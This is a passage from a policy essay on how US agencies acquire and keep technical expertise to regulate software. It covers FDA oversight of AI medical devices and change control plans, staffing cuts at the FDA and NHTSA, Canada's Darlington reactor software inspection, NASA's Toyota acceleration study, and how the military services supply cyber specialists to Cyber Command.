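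In 2011, an Institute of Medicine committee recommended that the FDA replace the 510(k) process, because comparing a new device with an old one does not establish that the new one is safe and effective. The FDA kept the process, which spares companies from repeating trials for minor variations and lets reviewers ask for more data when a difference worries them. That safeguard depends on reviewers being able to tell when a new algorithm is more than a minor variation.

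### Judging the company instead of the product

In July 2017 the FDA began the Pre-Cert (precertification) pilot. The agency would appraise a software developer's working practices, and a company that did well would face a shorter review of each product, or perhaps none for low-risk ones. The company would also have to monitor its products in use and share the results. John Downer had argued that aviation regulators end up judging designers because they can't judge every design. Pre-Cert would have made judging the developer official policy for medical software.

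The pilot ended in September 2022 without a working programme. The FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) attributes much of the trouble to the law. The agency enrolled only nine companies because it would have needed White House approval to ask ten or more the same questions. It could test the idea only on De Novo applications, so few products qualified. Any special conditions it wrote for a participant's product would also have applied to later equivalents from companies outside the pilot. It could not make participants provide more information than existing law required. The FDA concluded that it needed new legislation. At least one expert had warned it early that it lacked the authority, according to *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

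The appraisals also had problems that new powers would not have solved. FDA staff collected 250 indicators and metrics of good practice, such as how companies tracked defects and how often they withdrew an update. But they had begun the appraisals without fixed criteria, and the results were too vague to support decisions. Short summaries of the appraisals raised more questions for reviewers than they answered. A well-run company can still train a model on data from the wrong patients, and the FDA found that an appraisal could not replace checks of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk products.

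The pilot also relied on the premise that rigorous development produces safe software, and did not test whether companies with better appraisals had safer products. DO-178 has long faced the same objection, but it is more serious here because the appraisal would have replaced some of the product examination.

### Approving changes in advance

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA a narrower power, to authorise a predetermined change control plan as part of a company's application. The plan sets out changes the company expects to make later, and if the FDA authorises it, the company can make those changes without applying again. The FDA had already accepted a few such plans from 2020 onwards, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

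The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), asks for three things: a description of the changes, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Changes must generally stay within the device's intended use. An invented plan for a program that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays might contain the following:

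| Part of the plan | What the FDA authorises |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Retraining on new X-rays of adults, and accepting images from two additional scanner models |
| Changes that need a new application | Looking for other diseases, reading X-rays of children, or reporting results without a radiologist |
| Test | 1,000 X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training images, 400 of them showing a collapsed lung, with three radiologists deciding the correct answers |
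| Threshold | With 95 per cent confidence limits, the program finds at least 90 per cent of collapsed lungs overall and 85 per cent on each scanner model, with no more false alarms than the current version |
| Release | Two hospitals for the first month, with the old version kept ready |
| Rollback | If monthly checks by radiologists show that the program finds fewer than 88 per cent, the company restores the old version within a day and tells the hospitals |

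Suppose the company retrains the model, and the new version raises fewer false alarms and finds 376 of the 400 collapsed lungs, or 94 per cent. The lower confidence limit is

0.94 − 1.96 × √(0.94 × 0.06 / 400) ≈ 0.917,

which passes the overall threshold. But 100 of the 400 images came from one of the new scanners, and the program found 90 of those:

0.90 − 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 100) ≈ 0.841

This is below 85 per cent, so the company is not allowed to release the version for that scanner. If it had tested 200 such images and found the same 90 per cent, the limit would have been 85.8 per cent and the version would have passed. The result depends on the size of the test as well as the threshold, so the FDA's reviewer has to judge both.

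The reviewer should also ask how many times the company may try to pass the test. A version whose true performance is exactly at the threshold has about a 2.5 per cent chance of passing. If the company tests twenty such versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40 per cent. A good plan limits the number of attempts or requires new test images.

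Under the plan, the company runs the tests and decides whether the new version has passed, so the arrangement partly resembles delegation. The main difference is that the FDA fixes the permitted changes and the pass mark before anyone knows the results, whereas under the rule for changed aircraft Boeing itself identified which changes were significant. The 2022 law also limits the chain of comparisons by requiring a later device to use as its predicate the version that the FDA reviewed, not one the company has since altered under its plan.

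A plan covers only changes that the company can foresee. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that some modifications still require a new application. The plan also depends on the quality of its test. If the 1,000 X-rays include few patients with scarred lungs, every retrained version can pass the test and still miss collapsed lungs in those patients.

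### The evidence behind authorised AI devices

By September 2026 the FDA's list had grown to 1,614 AI devices, from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) classes about 76 per cent as radiology devices. Radiology suits the FDA's method well because the task is narrow, hospitals have millions of stored images for testing, and a radiologist usually also looks at the image.

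The public evidence for many of these devices is thin. *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) reports on a search for tests on patients or patient data behind 521 of them. The search found no published clinical validation for 226, or 43 per cent, and randomised trials for only 22. A hospital thinking of buying one of these devices therefore often can't check the evidence. The 226 may still have been tested before they reached the market, because the FDA may have seen unpublished results.

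Lee and colleagues (2025) studied recalls among 950 AI devices in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. Companies had recalled 60 of the devices a total of 182 times. The most common reason was a wrong diagnosis or measurement, and about 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. This doesn't prove that better testing would have prevented the recalls, since devices with and without validation may differ in other ways.

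About 6 per cent of the devices have had a recall, which is not alarming, particularly as some recalls only correct software or instructions. But recalls are a poor measure of how often a diagnostic program is wrong. A Therac-25 overdose left burns, whereas a patient whose tumour the software missed may never learn of the mistake, and the doctor may assume the tumour was too small to see.

### The FDA's software specialists

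The FDA has had an expert unit for this work, the Digital Health Center of Excellence, since 2020. The unit sits inside the device centre, where it writes policy and advises the reviewers who decide on individual products. This puts software specialists close to medical experts, such as heart and lung specialists, and gives them the legal powers of an established regulator, but it also exposes them to whatever happens to the rest of the agency.

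In February 2025 the government dismissed hundreds of probationary FDA employees, including device reviewers, and within days asked many of them to return. In March it announced it would cut about 3,500 more FDA jobs. It said it would spare reviewers, but others left on their own. The agency still had more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026, as Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*. Senior officials at the device centre said in October that they were focusing on restaffing, according to RAPS's *Tarver*. It is unclear how many of the departed staff knew about AI, but probationary employees are mostly recent recruits, and when an agency has just begun to hire for a new field, many of its specialists will be among them.

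The FDA's leadership has also been unstable. The agency named a deputy commissioner for technology and AI in September 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*. It had one acting commissioner in August and another in December. Gardner (2026) describes the latest change in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*. Some analysts expect no permanent commissioner before President Trump's term ends.

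### Models without a fixed intended use

None of the 1,614 devices uses generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Many companies want to build medical products on foundation models, general-purpose models that another company has trained. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, asking for advice on how to judge such products. The paper sets no policy and leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

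The collapsed-lung plan works because the program answers one question, so the company can collect examples and count the errors. A medical chatbot may receive any question in any wording, and may answer the same question differently each time. No set of 1,000 conversations would represent everything patients might ask. The FDA is therefore considering assessments modelled on the training of doctors, with examinations, supervised practice and periodic retesting. A weakness in the analogy is that people who pass a hard medical examination can nearly always understand simple instructions too, but examiners cannot assume this of an AI model.

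Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, makes the more basic objection that companies must derive their pass marks from a statement of what the product should do, but the paper does not explain how to write one for a product with such varied outputs. This resembles the problem of the wrong requirement in the Warsaw landing, but here the company may have no complete requirement at all.

The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the company monitored it closely afterwards. Lenz observes that the agency has suggested this trade before but been reluctant to make it. It is now trying something similar in its TEMPO pilot, in which it intends not to enforce the prior authorisation requirement for selected digital devices for chronic disease. FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency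 has not evaluated how well the devices work for the uses in the pilot. The devices' makers must instead report data from patients. Such monitoring works only if someone recognises the harm and reports it quickly. In the Therac-25 case, almost a year passed between the first overdose and the FDA's first demand for a repair plan.

Another difficulty is that the developer of a foundation model may update it without consulting the company whose medical product depends on it. According to Covington, the FDA's position is that the device maker must evaluate the finished product. Device makers could meet this requirement by contracting for a fixed version of the model and repeating their tests before moving to a new one. The FDA has also proposed that model developers voluntarily send it confidential information about their models, which device makers could cite in their applications.

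A change control plan could therefore work for a narrow product built on a general-purpose model, such as one that drafts X-ray reports for a radiologist to correct. For the underlying model, a regulator could borrow parts of the method by requiring the developer to repeat certain tests before each update, meet pass marks fixed in advance, release the update gradually and keep a way to return to the old version. The tests would catch a decline in anything they measure, but they would not show that the model is safe in untested uses. The developer also could not roll back copies that outsiders had already downloaded.

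The FDA's authority also depends on intended use, which the agency judges largely from the seller's claims. Commercial chatbots currently fall outside its oversight, though many people consult them about their health. According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, a study cited at an FDA advisory meeting found that nearly a quarter of people who used language models had used one for mental health. A company may need the FDA's permission to sell a therapy program for depression, but it does not need permission to offer a general assistant that gives the same advice to far more people.

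## Hiring, borrowing and keeping specialists

Agencies can fail at different stages of building and keeping expertise. In the early 1990s the FAA had too few technical specialists because it had not hired them, and in 2025 the FDA dismissed many of its newest employees. An agency has to notice that it lacks a skill, hire people who have it, teach them how the agency works, let them influence decisions and persuade them to stay. If it can't do all this in time, it can borrow experts from a university or another part of the government.

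### How the length of stay matters

If an agency hires at a steady rate, a simple formula gives the number of trained specialists it has at any time:

working specialists = hires per year × (years stayed − years in training)

Suppose an agency hires 20 AI specialists a year, each stays three years, and each spends the first year learning the agency's laws, products and procedures. It then employs 60 specialists, of whom 20 × (3 − 1) = 40 can work on their own. If people start leaving after two years, that number falls to 20 × (2 − 1) = 20, so shortening the stay by a third halves the number of specialists who can work on their own. To get back to 40, the agency would have to hire 40 people a year, and half of its specialists would always be trainees.

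The formula is crude because it counts trainees as contributing nothing and someone in their second year as equal to an engineer with twenty years' experience.

It also shows why the damage from dismissing newcomers takes time to appear. If the agency with 60 specialists dismisses its 20 trainees, it still has 40 people working that year. The next year 20 of those leave as usual, and nobody is ready to replace them. Even if the agency immediately resumes hiring 20 a year, it has only 20 working specialists that year and the year after.

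### Noticing the gap and hiring

Staff often know their agency lacks a skill before its managers act. In a survey of US federal employees reported by CIO Dive in 2024, about half did not believe their organisation had the right people to build, manage or buy AI, and around half saw no clear process for asking for what they needed. Formal planning varies widely between departments. In January 2025 GAO assessed five departments against 15 recommended practices for planning a cybersecurity workforce. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) fully met 14, while the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, met one.

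DHS hired cybersecurity staff slowly despite good planning. In 2014 Congress allowed it to create a separate personnel system for them, with higher pay and exemptions from many federal hiring rules. The Cybersecurity Talent Management System opened in November 2021 with a target of hiring 150 people in its first fiscal year. A month before that year ended, it had hired four, according to Defense One's *Almost No One Has Been Hired Through DHS' Much-Hyped Cyber Talent Program* (2022). The total reached 80 by April 2023, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DHS cyber talent management system boasts just 80 hires* (2023), and later 189, according to FedManager's *Filling Critical Cyber Jobs Focus of House Hearing*. The department had almost 2,000 cybersecurity vacancies.

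Those who joined seemed to stay. ExecutiveGov's *DHS CIO Eric Hysen Aims to Grow Cybersecurity Hiring Program* gives a two-year retention rate of 94 per cent. But hiring had started so slowly that few recruits can have been there for two years when the department gave that figure.

In October 2023, President Biden ordered a federal drive to hire AI staff. It brought in at least 172 people in its first five months, according to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024). That was more than twice as many as DHS had hired in almost a year and a half, though this time the whole government was recruiting. DHS had built a new personnel system and then had to fit it into its existing offices, while the AI drive mostly removed steps from the existing hiring process. Agencies could skip the usual rating and ranking of candidates or make temporary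 appointments of up to four years, and some made tentative offers at job fairs.

Applications to the government's technology programmes rose sharply, even though the task force admitted that agencies could not match private pay for technical jobs. Agencies outside the Defense Department planned to hire more than 500 additional people by September 2025 and said they needed over 350 beyond those.

These totals overstate how much the hiring drive helped oversight. The task force counted "AI and AI-enabling" roles, which included lawyers, programme managers and recruiters as well as computer scientists. Many new employees worked on using AI inside the government, for example to shorten waiting times for Social Security, and did not judge companies' products.

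### Training and a say in decisions

Some of the recruits came for a short time. Presidential Innovation Fellows, for instance, are senior technologists who advise an agency for a year. If a job takes a year to learn, a one-year fellow leaves before doing any of it alone. Short appointments are therefore better suited to work that needs little knowledge of the agency, such as repairing a website, than to judging whether a company has classified a hazard correctly. The US Digital Corps, a programme for people early in their careers, deals with this by turning a two-year fellowship into a permanent job.

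Temporary staff also find it hard to change how an agency makes decisions. Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) observes that permanent employees who dislike a project can wait until the visiting technologists leave. At the FAA, even permanent specialists had little influence because project engineers did not have to consult them. An agency can correct this by requiring a specialist to agree before it approves certain kinds of design, but then it needs enough specialists to avoid delaying projects.

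### Keeping them

The Trump administration dismissed many of the new AI staff within weeks of taking office in January 2025. Brookings points out that many of the AI recruits were still on probation, usually the first year of federal employment, when an agency can dismiss staff more easily. Others were on fixed terms or worked in technology offices that the administration closed or took over. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), a court later ruled the mass dismissals of probationary staff illegal but did not order agencies to take many of them back.

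There does not seem to be an official count of how many AI recruits remained. The best available figure comes from Angelica Quirarte, who had helped hire about 250 of them and resigned 23 days into the new administration. In April 2025, she estimated that about 10 per cent, or roughly 25 people, were still in the government (Bennett, 2025, *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*). This is one person's estimate, but other former officials also said that most had gone.

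The losses went well beyond AI specialists. Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* reports that 19,519 federal technology workers left between 20 January and the end of 2025. The government replaced only about one in nine, for a net loss of 17,228.

The same upheaval affected DHS's cyber recruits. Its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, dismissed 130 probationary employees in February 2025. CBS News reported that some of them had been hired through the special system. By January 2026 CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, but its acting head said "we have the staff that we need", according to Utility Dive. DHS does not appear to have published how many of the 189 still work there.

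CISA also paid a bonus to keep cybersecurity experts. An audit by the DHS inspector general found that nearly half of the agency's employees received it, including some without critical cybersecurity skills, according to FedScoop's *DHS watchdog finds mismanagement in critical cyber talent program*. The administration decided to end the bonus in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Slashes Pay Incentives at Already Weakened Cyber Agency* (2025). A bonus paid this widely is expensive and provides little evidence of whether extra pay keeps the people an agency most needs. In September 2025 GAO found that the government lacked good data on its cyber workforce and on which hiring initiatives worked.

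The government is recruiting technologists again, partly through a fixed-term scheme, the US Tech Force. Brookings considers such temporary posts useful but no substitute for permanent staff. Lawfare argued in 2025 that the dismissals may put off good candidates, because job security was one of the few things the government could offer that technology companies often could not.

### Darlington and David Parnas

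An agency that needs an answer within months may not be able to hire and train people in time. Canada's nuclear regulator, then called the Atomic Energy Control Board, was in this position in the late 1980s.

In 1982 the power company Ontario Hydro decided, with the board's agreement, to let computers make the shutdown decisions at its new Darlington plant, which no Canadian plant had done before. Darlington had two shutdown systems, both separate from the system that ran the reactor day to day. By the time the board became seriously worried about the software, programmers had already written and extensively tested it. Many design documents that a reviewer would want did not exist, and engineers had not agreed on what made software acceptable for such a job.

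For the board, as for the NRC, tests that worked for older equipment could not give enough confidence in software. *Inspection of Safety Critical Software* (2001), by Asmis, the official who had been responsible for accepting such software, describes how the board dealt with this problem.

The board hired David Parnas, a computer scientist who argued that engineers should describe software mathematically. Any section of a program turns one set of values into another, so a table can state what it does under every condition. In Parnas's method, inspectors write one table from the code and another from the requirements, then check that the two agree.

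In an invented example, a program must shut down a reactor if coolant flow is low and power is at least 5 per cent, but the programmer has written "more than 5" instead of "5 or more".

| Reactor power | Coolant flow | Requirement | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Low | Keep running | Keep running |
| Exactly 5% | Low | Shut down | Keep running |
| Above 5% | Low | Shut down | Shut down |
| Any | Normal | Keep running | Keep running |

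A tester who tried 4 per cent and 6 per cent would find nothing wrong. The comparison exposes the mistake because the tables have to cover every case.

At Darlington, inspectors did this by hand for the entire program text of both shutdown systems. The tools that translated the text into machine instructions had a good service record, and the inspectors checked them through testing rather than inspecting them. Staff at Ontario Hydro and at AECL, the plant's designer and the maker of the Therac-25, turned Parnas's ideas into a practical procedure. The board finished licensing the software in 1990, eight years after the decision to use computers. The dispute had delayed the plant. Asmis does not say by how long, but he describes the inspection as "manually intensive and exacting".

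Parnas also taught the board's engineers. Asmis credits him with using examples from conventional engineering to show that they could analyse software with mathematics they already knew. Cohen and Levinthal thought people learn most easily this way, by connecting new knowledge to old.

After the licence was settled, the board kept much of what it had learned. Parnas, Asmis and Madey published the approach in 1991 in *Assessment of safety-critical software in nuclear power plants*. A team inside the board under Artur Faya later pressed for a redesign of the Darlington software. The board, Ontario Hydro and AECL agreed on a set of documents for future projects, in which engineers write the mathematical requirements before the code rather than reconstructing them afterwards. A draft regulatory guide followed in 1999. Asmis wanted software to become an ordinary engineered component that a company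 could replace through a standard process.

This account comes from an official who helped run the work, so it may favour the board. The method could not reveal errors in the requirements, and it took too much labour to use on the software that controlled the reactor in normal operation. The board continued to buy outside help, but by 1995 it had staff who knew what to ask a contractor for. That year it paid for a study of the control computers at another plant, *Review of the Reliability of Bruce 'B' RRS Dual Computer System* (Arsenault, Manship and Levan, 1995).

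### Toyota and NASA

American carmakers certify that their new models meet federal standards and do not need a regulator's approval before selling them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates defects afterwards and can order a recall. By 2010 NHTSA had received many complaints of Toyotas speeding up when the driver did not intend it. In these cars the accelerator pedal sent an electronic signal to a computer, which opened the throttle, so a software or wiring fault was a possible cause.

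After Congress asked for an investigation, NHTSA called in NASA engineers who knew about computer-controlled electronics, electromagnetic interference and software to find out whether electronic faults or interference had played a part in the Toyota incidents. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* describes each function of the throttle system, the faults the engineers considered and the tests they ran. A separate appendix covers the software.

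After the ten-month study, the U.S. Department of Transportation announced in February 2011 that NASA had found no evidence of an electronic malfunction causing large unintended accelerations. NHTSA had already identified two mechanical causes, pedals that stuck and pedals that became trapped. NASA's engineers cautioned that failing to find an electronic fault did not prove that none existed, but the public message that Toyota's electronics were not to blame largely left out this caution.

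Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy critical of NHTSA, complained that the agency had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to work out how NHTSA and NASA had reached their conclusions.

In 2013 an Oklahoma jury heard a case about a 2005 Toyota Camry crash that killed a passenger. Michael Barr, a software engineer working for the plaintiffs, had examined Toyota's source code for much longer than NASA had. He testified that a small memory error could stop one of the program's tasks, leave the throttle open and disable some of the safeguards meant to catch such a failure. He also testified that NASA had wrongly believed the computer's memory corrected such errors. The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million in damages, and the company settled before the jury could consider punitive damages.

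The verdict does not show that NASA was wrong about the other incidents. Barr demonstrated a way the software could fail, and nobody could prove from the wreck that it had failed that way. But if his testimony about the memory is right, NASA's engineers lacked a basic fact about the equipment they were judging, much as the FAA did with MCAS.

In 2012 the National Academies reviewed how NHTSA had handled the complaints. Their committee accepted NHTSA's decision to close the investigation, but was troubled that the agency could not answer questions about electronics convincingly on its own. The committee thought NHTSA could not realistically employ every kind of specialist modern cars required. It recommended a standing panel of outside experts in electronics, software and human behaviour, and a review of the skills and resources NHTSA's defect investigators needed.

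The episode mainly left NHTSA with a research programme. The Department of Transportation had promised broad research on the reliability and security of electronic controls, and NHTSA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* still includes work on both. That research is useful, but unlike the Canadian board, NHTSA did not come away with a method for examining a carmaker's code.

### NHTSA and self-driving cars

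NHTSA created an Office of Automation Safety in 2023 to handle self-driving vehicles. In February 2025 the agency laid off 4 per cent of its staff (Laing, 2025, *U.S. auto safety agency that's probing Tesla cuts 4% of staff*). EVMagz, citing the Financial Times, put the number laid off at about 30, most of them from the new office, where many people were still on probation. The office lost almost half its team, according to Washington Post reporting summarised in *NHTSA Cuts Could Make Roads More Dangerous* (Ionescu, 2025).

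NHTSA replied that it had grown by 30 per cent under President Biden, to about 800 people, and was still considerably larger than before, Carrier Management (2025) reported. That was true in February, but many more employees left over the following months. In July, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that the department had not cut any safety-critical employees, according to Insurance Journal. NHTSA's budget request gives its staffing in full-time equivalents:

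| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole agency | 782 | 590 | 544 |
| Paid from the vehicle-safety account | 484 | 390 | 368 |

If the agency grew by 30 per cent to reach 800 people, it had about 615 before the expansion, so by 2026 it had lost all of that growth. The further fall in 2027 is mostly an accounting change, because support staff are moving to a fund shared across the department. The Office of Automation Safety still exists, but the budget request does not give its size. The agency's total headcount is a poor guide to how many people can assess driving software.

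NHTSA's assessments are becoming harder. NHTSA (2026) told Congress in March that it was finishing "introductory" research on the AI techniques used in automated driving and on ways to validate them. It was also studying simulation and independent devices that record what a self-driving vehicle does on the road. Much of its rule-making removes obstacles to these vehicles, such as the assumption in standards for lights, windscreen wipers and gear selectors that a car has a human driver.

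The Office of Management and Budget lists a harder project, which is to decide how to measure whether an automated vehicle drives safely. NHTSA expects to identify the driving skills that matter and test them in an objective, repeatable way. By July 2026 the administration was preparing safety requirements for how these vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Agency staff will have to decide which situations to test and how well a car must perform, and they will find this hard to do without relying heavily on the companies' engineers. In 2026 GAO was still asking the department for a comprehensive plan for automated vehicles and reporting gaps in its workforce planning.

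Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, changed its software after some of its cars illegally passed stopped school buses. Reports of such incidents continued, and NHTSA is now investigating whether the change worked, in a case covering nearly 2,900 vehicles, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). To judge the change, investigators need to know what the company altered, whether its tests resemble the streets where the cars failed, and whether the cars became worse at something else as a result.

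### When borrowing works

Inspectors could answer Parnas's question completely, because the code and the requirements were both written down and they could compare the two in full. NASA had to search for any electronic fault that might open a throttle, and such a search can find a fault but can't rule one out. NHTSA would have learned more from a narrower question, such as whether any single memory error could both open the throttle and disable the safeguards. Choosing that question takes some knowledge of software, so an agency with no absorptive capacity of its own will tend to ask for too much or for the wrong thing.

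Access also mattered. The Canadian board could refuse a licence until the inspection was complete, which gave Ontario Hydro and AECL a strong reason to open up the code and pay for the labour. NHTSA, by contrast, was studying cars already on the road. An agency that borrows experts therefore needs to use its legal powers to get them access to the source code, the test records and the engineers who wrote them, and to verify what the company tells them.

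The two cases differed most in who received the answer. At Darlington it went to officials who had worked with Parnas, had to make the licensing decision, and would regulate the same plant for years. They turned the method into standing requirements. NASA's engineers delivered a report and went back to other work. A regulator could retain more of what visiting specialists know by assigning two or three of its own staff to work alongside them throughout, though those staff would also have to stay long enough afterwards to use what they had learned.

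Borrowed experts have an advantage over hired ones because they usually don't depend on the industry for their next job. A finding from NASA or a university may carry more weight in a public dispute than one from an agency that people already distrust. But borrowing suits questions that come up once. NASA took ten months to examine Toyota's throttle electronics, and a self-driving car company can change its software many times in that period. NHTSA needs permanent staff for checks that it must repeat after every important update, and they can call in outsiders for the faults they cannot explain.

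## Cyber forces lent by the military services

US Cyber Command conducts the American military's operations in computer networks. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps recruit and train nearly all of its uniformed specialists and lend them to the command, often for about three years. Cyber Command breaks into foreign networks and defends American ones, but it doesn't examine products or license companies as a regulator might. The command's history is therefore useful for learning how old hierarchies treat new specialists, though it offers little guidance on how to approve software.

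### From a task force to a command

In June 1997 a team from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, played the attacker in a Pentagon exercise called Eligible Receiver. The team got into military computers using widely available tools. Nobody was clearly in charge of responding, because each service defended its own networks. The following February, real intruders broke into military computers while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. They turned out to be two teenagers in California and a young Israeli. In December 1998 the Pentagon set up a joint task force of about two dozen people to coordinate the defence of its networks.

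By the mid-2000s one task force handled cyber defence and another organisation prepared cyber attacks. Both worked under Strategic Command, which is best known for controlling nuclear weapons. In 2008 malicious software got into the military's classified networks, and in June 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered the military to create Cyber Command, which absorbed both groups. It started work in 2010, still under Strategic Command, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of a Potential Cyber Military Service* (2026). Congress authorised its promotion in 2016, and in May 2018 it became a full combatant command, whose leader answers directly to the defence secretary.

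U.S. Cyber Command's main units form the Cyber Mission Force, which the Pentagon began building in 2012. By 2018 the force had 133 teams and about 6,200 people. Some teams track and block foreign attackers, some conduct operations for other commands, some protect military networks, and the rest supply analysis and planning.

### One leader for two organisations

Since 2010, one officer at a time has led both Cyber Command and the NSA, an arrangement known as the dual hat. The new command needed people who could enter a foreign network unnoticed, and the NSA already had them, along with the infrastructure they worked from. The NSA lent staff and equipment to the command, which would otherwise have spent years building its own.

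A single leader can also settle a common dispute quickly. Suppose intelligence officers are reading an enemy's messages on a server that military operators want to shut down. The shutdown would cut off that intelligence, and a leader responsible for both jobs has a reason to weigh both.

Critics think intelligence gathering too often took priority over cyber operations. Ashton Carter, who was defence secretary until January 2017, wrote later that year that Cyber Command's work against the Islamic State had largely disappointed him. He complained that when the command produced something useful, intelligence agencies tended to delay or resist its use for fear of losing information. This is one official's recollection, and it is not only about the NSA.

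The command also came to depend on unreliable help. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that most of the assumptions behind the command's founding, including those about what the NSA would share, had proved wrong or out of date. The two organisations compete for staff as well. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral who campaigns for a separate cyber service, complained in the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *FDD Media Call* (2026) that the NSA "picks off the top people".

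Because the two organisations share a leader, they also lose one at the same time. President Trump dismissed General Timothy Haugh in April 2025, and a permanent successor, General Joshua Rudd, took over only in March 2026. Rudd had spent most of his career in special forces and soon ordered two reviews of the command, one by its own senior leaders and one by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, according to The Record's *Rudd orders Cyber Command reviews as Pentagon presses reform agenda*. Congress has nevertheless in effect preserved the dual hat by restricting how the Pentagon may spend its money under the defence law for fiscal 2026, according to The Record's *Trump signs defense bill allocating millions for Cyber Command*.

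### Which cyber work won status

Armed forces give rank and money mainly to people who fight, and for decades they treated computer work as support. *What Is a Cyber Warrior?* (2021), by Rebecca Slayton, a science and technology scholar at Cornell University, traces how this changed between the late 1960s and 2018. She found that the military fairly readily recognized work directed at an adversary as warfighting, such as breaking into an enemy network or hunting an intruder. It mostly did not extend that recognition to work on its own weaknesses, such as patching software and training users.

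The difference has little to do with which work prevents more harm. A sergeant who prevents an attack by patching a server has nothing to put in a promotion file, while a team that removes an intruder from an unpatched server may be credited with a successful mission. Some of the difference may reflect scarcity, since fewer people can break into a foreign network than can install an update. But Slayton's account fits what happened at the FAA, where engineers had to leave certification to be promoted.

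Cyber specialists gained most when a service gave them their own career path. In 2014 the Army made cyber a separate branch, like infantry or artillery, so that officers could spend their careers in it. The Navy did not create a dedicated specialty for cyber warfare officers until 2023, thirteen years after Cyber Command began work.

### How the services supply the command

Force generation means recruiting, training and equipping military units for a commander to use. Since a 1986 reform, the services have generated forces and the combatant commands have used them. This works well for submarines, because the Navy wants good submarine crews no matter who commands them. But Cyber Command draws on four services, and cyber operations are not the main business of any of them.

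An imaginary recruit who writes good code and joins the Navy would go through these steps:

1. The Navy recruits and tests the applicant. Montgomery says that recruiters care more about push-ups and running times than about whether someone can program, and that the Navy steers its best test scorers towards nuclear reactors.
2. The Navy arranges the training. If the recruit is to become an interactive on-net operator, who works inside an adversary's network, the advanced course alone takes one to three years.
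3. The Navy assigns the recruit to one of the teams it supplies, and Cyber Command gives the team its missions.
4. The Navy pays the salary and decides on any bonus. An Air Force operator at the next desk may get a different bonus for the same job.
5. The Navy decides on promotion and the next posting, which may have nothing to do with computers.

Cyber Command has full control only over the missions. The Pentagon admits that operators often had to move to an unrelated job after three years in a critical cyber job, and that many left for private companies instead.

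### Where the supply breaks down

The services reached their target of 133 teams before they had trained them properly. Inside Defense reports that GAO found readiness "generally low" because Pentagon leaders had put their own deadline for building the force ahead of training. The number of teams is therefore a poor measure of what the force could do. GAO also found that the Army and Air Force needed better plans for training replacements, according to Defense Daily's *GAO*.

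Training an on-net operator costs between $220,000 and $500,000, according to GAO figures reported by DefenseScoop. As with civilian specialists, long training makes early departures expensive. Yet GAO's *Military Cyber Personnel* (2022) found that only the Navy and Air Force clearly required three years of service after the training. The Marine Corps had no such rule, and the Army's was unclear.

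Bonuses can be good value at these prices. Army officials told GAO that replacing a certified operator cost about $400,000, while the retention bonus was $92,000, according to C4ISRNET's *Military’s special pay keeps cyber experts from jumping ship* (2022). If a bonus goes to everyone with that training, it pays for itself as long as

92,000 / 400,000 = 23 per cent

of the recipients stay because of it and would otherwise have left. GAO's figures don't show whether the real share is higher or lower.

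Lonergan and Montgomery (2024) argued for a new cyber service in *United States Cyber Force*. They drew on more than 75 interviews with American military officers, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, the Washington think tank that published the study. They concluded that recruits arrive with inconsistent skills, that incentives differ widely between services, and that promotion systems designed for fighting on land, at sea or in the air hold good operators back. GAO, which was not arguing for a new service, found several of the same problems. Interviews cannot show that a new service would do better.

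Montgomery used to say that the force had too few people. He corrected this after someone from the NSA told him that the total was closer to sufficient than he implied and that the real shortage was of the most highly skilled experts. Recruiting more beginners won't fix that shortage soon. He also says that people leave more because of frustration with how the military organises cyber work than because of pay.

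Few cyber specialists reach senior ranks. Representative Pat Fallon said that of about 13 generals and admirals at Cyber Command, only one had a cyber background, and that officer held the lowest of those ranks. *Implementing Cybercom 2.0 Should Not Postpone Establishing a Cyber Force* (Lonergan and Montgomery, 2026) quotes the remark as evidence that the services have failed to develop cyber leaders.

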